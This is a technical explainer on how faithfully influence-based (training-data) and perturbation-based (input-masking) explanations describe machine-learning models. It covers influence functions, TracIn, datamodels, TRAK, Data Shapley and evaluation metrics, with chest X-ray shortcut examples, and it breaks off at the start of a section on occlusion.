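# Training-data influence and input masking: how faithfully and reliably do they explain machine-learning models?

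## What do the two kinds of explanation claim about a model?

Training fits a machine-learning model to examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A model may have millions or billions of parameters, and a person can't tell from reading them why an input led to a particular output. Explanation methods give a shorter account of a single output, and two large families of them work by removal. An *influence-based explanation* scores each training example by how much it contributed to the output. A *perturbation-based explanation* scores each part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, by masking or replacing parts and recording how the output changes. The *query* is the output being explained, together with its input where that matters.

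People use such explanations as evidence of why a model did what it did. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An explanation that misdescribes the model would mislead both the doctor and the applicant.

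### An X-ray classifier and a metal tag

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

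Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so an image's source was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. Heat maps showed that a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, contributed strongly to that network's predictions.

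To check whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital to predict the disease, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence of a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The signal may not come from the token alone, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

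Researchers still study such shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut in classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The drain is a treatment, so a classifier that relies on it may miss patients who have not yet been treated.

Suppose a classifier relies only on the hospital tag, and it labels a tagged X-ray as pneumonia. A good perturbation-based explanation should give the tag the highest scores. A good influence-based explanation should return training images that have the same tag and the label "pneumonia". The scores show what to cover up in the next X-ray, and the training images show where the classifier's reliance on the tag came from and which data to repair.

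### Two counterfactual questions

Write D for the training set, θ(D) for the parameters that training on D produces, and f(x, θ) for the model's output on input x, for instance the probability of pneumonia. A perturbation-based explanation concerns what the same model would have produced if some part S of the input had been missing:

effect of S = f(x, θ(D)) − f(x without S, θ(D))

An influence-based explanation keeps the input and changes the model. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), framed the question as how the model's predictions would change without a given training point z:

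effect of z = f(x, θ(D)) − f(x, θ(D without z))

This is the *leave-one-out effect*. Han and colleagues, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), read a positive score as a forecast that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score as a forecast that removing it would raise that confidence. In the X-ray case, a tagged image labeled "healthy" should have a negative score because it weakens the link between tag and disease.

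Each formula leaves a choice open. An image has no "missing" pixels, so masking part of it requires a *replacement value*. The corner that held the tag could become a grey square, a patch of plain background, or the same corner of another hospital's X-ray, including its tag. In that last case the output might fall much further. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare two common ways of drawing replacement values from data: ignoring the rest of the input, or choosing values that fit it. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. They conclude that every method for scoring input features makes assumptions.

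Removing a training example is better defined, because one can delete it and train again. But the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary by chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. Researchers therefore usually try to predict the average output over many runs. An influence score tested this way describes the training procedure, which can produce many different models, while a masking score describes only the model in use.

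Leaving out a single example also seldom changes a model's overall behaviour much, because training sets typically contain millions to billions of examples, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Variation between training runs can easily hide such a small effect, which is one reason tests of influence scores usually remove large groups of examples.

### The shared structure

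Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the two families differ mainly in what they score. Both remove something, measure how the output changes and summarise the changes as scores. Methods in one family therefore have counterparts in the other, although separate research communities developed them and gave them unrelated names.

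| Technique | Scores for parts of an input | Scores for training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item at a time | Occlusion: cover a patch with a grey square | Leave-one-out: retrain without one example |
| Average an item's contribution over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to the results of many removals | LIME | Datamodels |
| Use derivatives | Gradient-based attribution | Influence functions |

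The averages in the second row are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the items could be added. The linear model in the third row is a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates how the original model responds when items are removed.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods that remove input features in terms of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise each feature's part in it. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. The same three choices apply to training data. A researcher can retrain the model or estimate the result of retraining, track the model's loss or its confidence, and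 report single removals or averages over many.

The two kinds of explanation differ more in how much computation they need than in their logic. Covering each patch of a seven-by-seven grid in turn takes 49 extra runs of a finished model, while leaving out each of 100,000 training images in turn takes 100,000 rounds of training. Influence methods for large models therefore approximate the effect of leaving out an example, and their scores can be wrong even about that effect. A simple occlusion score avoids this error because the method actually runs the model on the covered image, though that image may not be a sensible input.

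*Gradient-based attribution* scores each part of an input using the output's derivative, without masking anything. Covert and colleagues describe it as working with infinitesimally small perturbations and leave it outside their class of removal methods. Its results can differ from those of masking. Suppose the classifier's output rises with the brightness of the tag and reaches its ceiling at half brightness. At full brightness, dimming the tag slightly changes nothing, so the derivative is zero, yet masking the tag would lower the output. Gradient-based attribution is therefore a separate family, which many studies test alongside perturbation-based explanations. Influence functions also use derivatives, but they use them to estimate the leave-one-out effect, so they belong with the influence-based methods.

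### Faithfulness, reliability and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that its scores match what changes the model's output, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the actual basis of the forecast.

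In the X-ray case, a heat map highlighting a cloudy patch of lung would look convincing to a radiologist. But if the classifier used only the tag, that map would be false, and a faithful map would highlight the tag, even though that would look like a malfunction.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark, found that the explanation that agrees best with human judgment can pick out words that affect the model less. It collected texts in which people had marked the words that support the correct answer, then scored several kinds of explanation for agreement with those marks and for how much the words they selected affected the model's prediction. On film reviews, explanations from attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each word feeds into the next step) agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting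 the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's predicted probability more, by an average of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. The models are old, but the need to measure the two qualities separately does not depend on which models are tested.

An explanation that helps people isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

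*Reliability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same across reruns and irrelevant changes, and resists manipulation. It does not guarantee faithfulness. For example, a program that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing about the tag. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that some papers use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity", a word that usually means faithfulness.

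### The missing answer key

Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers cannot look up the true scores. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that people cannot supply them either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to rely on proxies, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

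Part of the difficulty is that "ground truth" has two meanings, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates. It can mean the features responsible for the label in the world, such as fluid in the lung, or the features that influence the model, whether or not they should. Judging faithfulness requires the second kind, but a radiologist's outline of the diseased area gives only the first. Removing features from real images doesn't reliably identify the ones that influence the model, because something has to replace them, and the replacement can create artefacts or an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by generating artificial data whose parts they can remove cleanly. This lets them establish which features influence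 the model, but the results are less informative about photographs or medical scans.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this worry in its definition of faithfulness, which has two requirements. The scores must predict the measured effects of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Most masking tests check only the first requirement.

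Retraining a model without some of its training data can in principle show whether an influence-based explanation is right, but it takes a lot of computation and the results are noisy. Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urge, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some inputs.

### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test for influence scores compares predicted with measured results of retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it because the older habit of inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective; two pictures can look alike without either having much effect on how a model treats the other. Their *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) takes these steps:

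1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each.
2. Record each new model's output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, then average it over many queries.

An equivalent version, which *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) uses, works with changes from the model trained on all the data. The ranking comes out the same, because the scores of the kept and the removed examples always add up to the same total. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation is

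ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Suppose we retrain the X-ray classifier four times, leaving out a different group of images each time. The numbers below are the changes in the model's pneumonia score on the tagged query.

| Retraining | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted rank | Measured rank | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
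| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The order predicted by the influence scores is correct except that A and B are swapped. If every prediction were a hundred times larger, ρ would still be 0.8. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation doesn't measure whether predicted changes have the right size. A high LDS therefore supports claims about the order of the changes, but not about their size.

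Real evaluations need far more than four retrainings. Bae and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), used 100 subsets and trained several models on each, with different random seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out what happens when the seeds are too few. Let λ be the variance that comes from training randomness divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset, and let R be the number of seeds per subset. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

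observed score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

and the rank version shrinks in a similar way. For a small image classifier they estimated λ at 3.43. A true correlation of 0.8 would then show up as about 0.62 with five seeds and 0.38 with one. For a language model on a question-answering task λ was only 0.19, and five seeds would give about 0.79. A low LDS can therefore reflect noisy training as well as poor influence scores, and comparing raw values across datasets is unsafe. Vary and colleagues also show how to estimate λ and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer retrainings.

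### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most familiar tests for scores on parts of an input come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to its original prediction, and let r be the parts with the highest scores.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top-scored parts are removed, and it should be large for a faithful explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts are kept, and it should be small, so a lower sufficiency score is better. Both depend on how many parts count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

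Suppose the imaginary classifier gives the tagged X-ray a probability of 0.90. Masking the tag lowers this to 0.30, while masking everything else lowers it only to 0.85. An explanation that marks the tag then has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05, which are both good scores.

Suppose the image also contains a line of scanner text that identifies the hospital as well as the tag does. Masking the tag then barely changes the output, because the text remains, so comprehensiveness falls to nearly zero. Sufficiency stays excellent, because the tag alone still produces the diagnosis. The same explanation therefore passes one test and fails the other. This can happen with real classifiers, since Zech and colleagues found that many regions of an X-ray identified the hospital.

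Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts are general. Any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Of the input-side measures, infidelity is the most similar to the LDS. It adds up the features' scores, weighted by how far each feature was altered, to predict the change in the output, then averages the squared error over many alterations. Unlike the LDS, it penalises predictions of the wrong size.

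In their view, these conflicts do not come only from faulty measurements of one hidden quantity. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine which comparisons count, so that choice has to depend partly on the explanation's purpose. A hospital needs to test comprehensiveness if it wants to know whether covering the tags would fix its classifier, and sufficiency if it is worried that a tag alone can trigger a diagnosis.

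## How is a training example's influence calculated?

Measuring an example's leave-one-out effect directly requires retraining the model without that example, and doing this for every example quickly becomes impractical. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) wrote unusually fast code that trained a small image classifier in 17 seconds on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. Even at that speed, retraining once for each photograph would take one processor almost ten days. For a large language model, even one extra training run is usually too expensive.

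Researchers therefore estimate the leave-one-out effect instead of measuring it. The best-known estimate is the *influence function*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller problems. Koh and Liang brought the technique to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they mention an early study with 24 examples and 10 parameters.

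### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on example z when its parameters are θ. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ\* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N training examples. The gradient ∇L contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. The *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of J and describes its curvature.

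Because calculus works with gradual changes, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gradually reduces a training example's weight in its derivation, rather than deleting the example all at once.

1. **Downweight the example.** Subtract a small multiple ε of its loss from the training objective, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise J(θ) − ε L(z, θ). At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = 1/N the example no longer counts at all, which is the same as removing it.

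2. **Differentiate the optimum.** The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

   ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

   Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

   H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ\*), and so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

3. **Extend the line to full removal.** This derivative is the rate at which the parameters start to move. Assuming that they keep moving at that rate until ε = 1/N,

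   θ without z ≈ θ\* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

4. **Apply the chain rule to the query.** The change in the loss on a query q is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

   change in L(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The two gradients measure how similar the directions are in which the training example and the query would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. Removing an example shifts the parameters less in directions of high curvature, where a small move raises the training loss a lot, than in flat directions.

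A positive result means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example supported the output. Published formulas often start with a minus sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces this sign to Koh and Liang's original version, which describes adding weight to an example instead of removing the example. Many implementations drop the factor 1/N because it doesn't affect the ranking.

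### A worked example

For example, a model might have a single parameter θ and the training data 0, 2, 4 and 10. The loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so θ\* = 4. Its second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this example moves the parameter to 4 + ¼ × (−6) = 2.5, but the mean of 0, 2 and 4 is 2. The predicted shift is too small because H includes the curvature of all four examples, and the three that remain supply only ¾ of it. Dividing the predicted shift of −1.5 by ¾ gives the exact shift, −2. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and for the mean of 50,000 numbers it would be 0.002% of the shift.

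If the query is the value 1, its loss at θ = 4 is ½ × 3² = 4.5, and its gradient is 3. The formula predicts a change of 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The loss actually falls to 0.5, a change of −4. The two figures are fairly close partly because two errors offset each other. The predicted shift is too small, but the straight-line approximation to the query's loss overestimates how much any shift towards the query reduces that loss.

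| Example removed | Predicted change in the query's loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | −4 |

The predictions rank the examples correctly, so their rank correlation with the true values is 1, although the prediction for 0 is too small by more than a third. The table also shows that influence differs from similarity. Examples 0 and 2 are equally close to the query, but 0 has twice the predicted influence because it is further from the mean and shifts it more. Koh and Liang point out the same pattern in logistic regression, a simple classifier, where examples with a high training loss have more influence and outliers can therefore dominate.

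### Two assumptions, and damping

The derivation assumes that the training objective is *strongly convex*, meaning that the loss surface curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. This guarantees that H has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has converged to that point, because otherwise the gradient in step 2 isn't zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters can satisfy both conditions.

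Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, and developers often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. Where training stops, the loss surface may be flat in some directions and curve downward in others.

For example, suppose the curvature is 2 in one direction, 0.001 in another and −0.5 in a third. The inverse Hessian multiplies the corresponding parts of the gradient by 0.5, 1,000 and −2. The nearly flat direction dominates the result, and the third part has the wrong sign. If the curvature in any direction is exactly zero, the inverse doesn't exist.

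The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the three multipliers become 0.33, 1 and 2. The constant has to be larger than the size of the most negative curvature. Most recent methods avoid this requirement by using the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which approximates H by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. For the usual loss functions, this approximation never has negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

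Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it has the same effect as a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖² on moving away from the trained parameters. In the worked example, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift from −1.5 to −0.75. A damped influence function therefore estimates how the parameters would respond if this penalty held them near their trained values, which can differ considerably from the result of retraining from scratch. The choice of λ can also affect the ranking, because curvature matters less as λ grows, until the ranking depends only on how well the gradients match.

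### Handling the Hessian of a large network

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, and the query's gradient. This product is a vector that has to be computed only once per query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of that vector and the example's gradient.

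*Iterative solvers* find this vector without ever writing down the Hessian. They rely on an algorithm that multiplies the Hessian by any given vector at about the cost of computing a gradient. Koh and Liang used two such solvers. The first, conjugate gradients, goes through the whole dataset at every step. The second, known as LiSSA, uses a small random sample each time and repeats the update

r ← v + (I − H) r

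where v is the query's gradient and r is the current estimate of H⁻¹v. With a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards the right answer, 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the same process needs hundreds of steps. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, and every new query starts the process again.

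Their alternative is to fit a simplified Hessian once and reuse it for every query. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the fact that, in a basic layer, the gradient of the weights for one example is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. The method assumes that weights in different layers don't interact and that, within a layer, the inputs are statistically independent of the derivatives. The curvature of each layer then factors into a matrix A for the inputs and a matrix S for the derivatives. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and S together have two million. If V is the layer's part of the query's gradient, the vector needed is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

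*EK-FAC*, the eigenvalue-corrected version, takes the main directions of curvature from A and S but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients, which requires another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. For simplicity, they scored only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of such a model's parameters.

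The correction that EK-FAC adds to K-FAC may matter less than other choices, such as how the gradients are compressed. On a small language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores. The correlation between scores from two ways of compressing the gradients was only 0.20 to 0.75. The comparison used only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern, and it doesn't show which compression method is closer to the exact formula.

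Even when the Hessian takes little computation, the formula still needs the gradient of every candidate training example. Computing these gradients for a whole training corpus takes about as much computation as training the model, so compression is necessary. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first considered only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which biases the search against passages related in meaning but not in wording. The second processed many queries in a single pass through the data, keeping a compressed copy of each query's gradient in memory.

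*TrackStar* compresses the training gradients instead, so that one pass serves all future queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculate its scores as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each training example and each query.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so that a few parameters with very large gradients don't dominate.
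3. Multiply by a random matrix that reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Such random projections approximately preserve dot products.
4. Correct for curvature with a matrix estimated from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries. Including the queries suppresses about 1,000 directions that they have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
5. Scale every vector to length one and take the dot product.

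Chang and colleagues applied this method to a model with eight billion parameters and its full training corpus of 365 million passages. An index of that size holds about 24 trillion numbers, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the full gradients would contain. Scaling the vectors prevents passages with unusually large gradients from topping every ranking, but it turns the score into a similarity between −1 and 1, which no longer predicts how much the loss would change. Because step 4 uses the queries' own gradients, an example's score for one query can depend on which other queries the researcher included.

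The simplest option is *gradient similarity*, which leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. It needs no pass over the data to fit a curvature matrix, so it requires the least computation of any method. Koh and Liang demonstrated its drawback on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image with the same label as the query appears helpful and every other image appears harmful. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images have the same label as the query.

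### TracIn follows the training run

Influence functions use only the final model. *TracIn*, which Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up each example's effects during training. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, from influence functions and retraining methods, which define influence by changing the training set.

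Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on some examples. In the ideal version of TracIn, each step uses one example, and an example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole of training.

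Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and takes one step for each example, in the order 0, 2, 4, 10, each time moving halfway to the example. The query's loss starts at 0.5 and is 0.5, 0, 1.125 and 13.78 after the successive steps. Each example's score is the drop in loss during its step, so the scores are 0, 0.5, −1.125 and −12.66. If the order is reversed, the example 0 scores 2.34 instead of 0, because the earlier steps leave a large error for its step to reduce. Real training takes much smaller steps and visits each example many times, which should weaken this dependence on order.

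The ideal version would require the query to be available during training. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the fall in loss at each step by a product of gradients,

η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

where η is the size of the step. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change at each step. It also makes it possible to divide the effect of a step among several examples, which matters because real training processes examples in batches.

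The practical version, TracInCP, sums these products over a few *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters that developers save during training. This removes the effect of the order in which the examples appeared. It also makes the scores depend on which checkpoints are used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Late checkpoints contain little information because the loss has almost stopped changing and the gradients are small. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did. Gradient similarity at the end of training is the same as TracInCP with only the last checkpoint.

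Garima and colleagues argue that their question is better than the leave-one-out question when the training data contain copies. Deleting one of two identical examples may change nothing, even if the pair had a large effect, while TracIn gives both a score. The argument is sound if the aim is to describe what happened during training. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what deleting an example would do, because TracIn doesn't account for how later training steps would have differed without that example.

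### Datamodels and TRAK

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues estimate influence by training a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and recording its output on the query. They then fit a linear surrogate that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset. An example's influence score is its weight in the surrogate. They fit the surrogate with the lasso, which favours solutions in which most weights are zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only some of the training data.

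There are six ways to train the one-parameter model on half of the data. The query's average loss is 12.83 over the three pairs that contain 10 and 0.83 over the three that don't. This difference of 12 is three times the leave-one-out effect, because 10 makes up half of a training set of two but only a quarter of the full set. A datamodel's scores therefore depend on subset size, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the most useful size varied between settings.

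"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" trained 300,000 models on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10, and up to 1.5 million for other subset sizes. It reused the same models for every query, so it could fit a separate surrogate for each of the dataset's 60,000 images. The method doesn't require gradients, a Hessian or an assumption of convergence, and its scores describe the training procedure rather than any particular model.

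*TRAK*, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced together with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), aims at the same target with far fewer models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression in which each example's gradient serves as its input, and statisticians have had a good formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression since the 1980s. After random projection shortens the gradients, the score of training example i for query q is

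φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(q) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the query and the example, Φ is the table of all the training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives the example's correct label. The factor 1 − pᵢ is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 0.4 when it is 0.6, so examples the model already labels correctly with high confidence have little influence.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. Park and colleagues show that the same score follows from an influence function with the Gauss–Newton approximation, so TRAK belongs to both groups of methods. The original formula also has a correction like the division by ¾ in the worked example, but they left it out because it made little difference.

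TRAK takes two further steps to bring its scores closer to those of datamodels. It averages its results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce random variation. It then shrinks every score towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, with the cut-off that gives the best LDS on the models already trained. In 2023 tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK reached an LDS similar to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

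### Data Shapley

*Data Shapley* scores each training example by its Shapley value, its average contribution over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair way to pay people for their data. They start from three conditions. An example that never changes the model's performance has no value, two examples that always make the same contribution have equal value, and values for separate test questions add up. Apart from a constant factor, only one formula satisfies all three:

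value of z = (1/N) Σ [V(S with z) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets the same size as S.

In the one-parameter model, adding the example 10 to a training set of one other example raises the query's loss by 11 on average. With two other examples the increase is 6.04, and with all three it is 4, the leave-one-out effect. Data Shapley averages the effect over training sets of every size, including small ones, where each example matters more.

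The number of subsets doubles with every extra example, so 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. Instead of evaluating every subset, Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the examples. They add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of the full dataset, they stop and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. Researchers can also value groups of examples, which leaves fewer items to value. Ghorbani and Zou did this for patient records from 22 British health centres, and one centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer.

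According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Data Shapley is increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. Most of this work values training examples by their effect on a model's overall performance. But an example's overall value is the sum of its values for individual test questions, so the same method can explain a model's response to a single question.

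### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what a researcher must have in order to use them, and in the question that their scores answer.

| Method | What it needs | What its score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | At least one retraining per example | The change in the output if this example alone were missing |
| Influence function (K-FAC, EK-FAC) | The final model, gradients and an approximate Hessian | The same change, for a model held near its trained parameters |
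| TrackStar | The final model, compressed gradients and a curvature correction | How closely the example's corrected gradient matches the query's |
| Gradient similarity | The final model and gradients | How closely the uncorrected gradients match |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints, gradients and step sizes | How far training on this example lowered the query's loss in this run |
| Datamodels | Retraining on many random subsets (300,000 to 1.5 million for CIFAR-10) | The example's average effect when training uses a random part of the data |
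| TRAK | A few trained models and gradients | An approximation to the datamodel score |
| Data Shapley | Many retrainings on subsets of every size | The example's fair share of the model's performance |

Access to checkpoints and training data often determines which method can be used. TracIn needs checkpoints, which are seldom available for a model that someone else trained. Methods based on retraining need the training data and a lot of computation, but they work for any kind of model, including decision trees, which have no gradients.

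When there is enough compute to run several methods, the choice depends on the question. Suppose the X-ray training set contains a thousand tagged pneumonia images, and any hundred of them are enough to teach the classifier to rely on the tag. Deleting one changes almost nothing, so an accurate leave-one-out score is close to zero for all thousand. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the training set would give much the same result, because about 500 tagged images remain each time. If the subsets are a tenth of the training set, only about a hundred remain, and each one starts to matter. Data Shapley would also give every image some value, because in some orders it is added before the classifier has learned the shortcut. The near-zero leave-one-out scores correctly predict that deleting any single image won't remove the shortcut, but they could badly mislead an investigator who asks where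 it came from.

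## How is the effect of masking part of an input calculated?

Running a trained model on one masked input is simple, but there are many ways to mask an input. An input with d parts has 2^d subsets of parts that could stay visible. An image divided into a seven-by-seven grid has about 563 trillion. Each method runs the model on some of these subsets and summarises the results, usually as one score per part.

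Let v(S) be the model's output when the parts in S are visible and the rest are replaced. For an input with two parts, all the subsets fit in a small table. Suppose a sentiment model rates a text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and masking a word means deleting it.

| Visible text | Model's output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

The query is the output of 0.1 for "not good".

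### Occlusion

*Occlusion* masks one part at a time and leaves the others in place:

score of i = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

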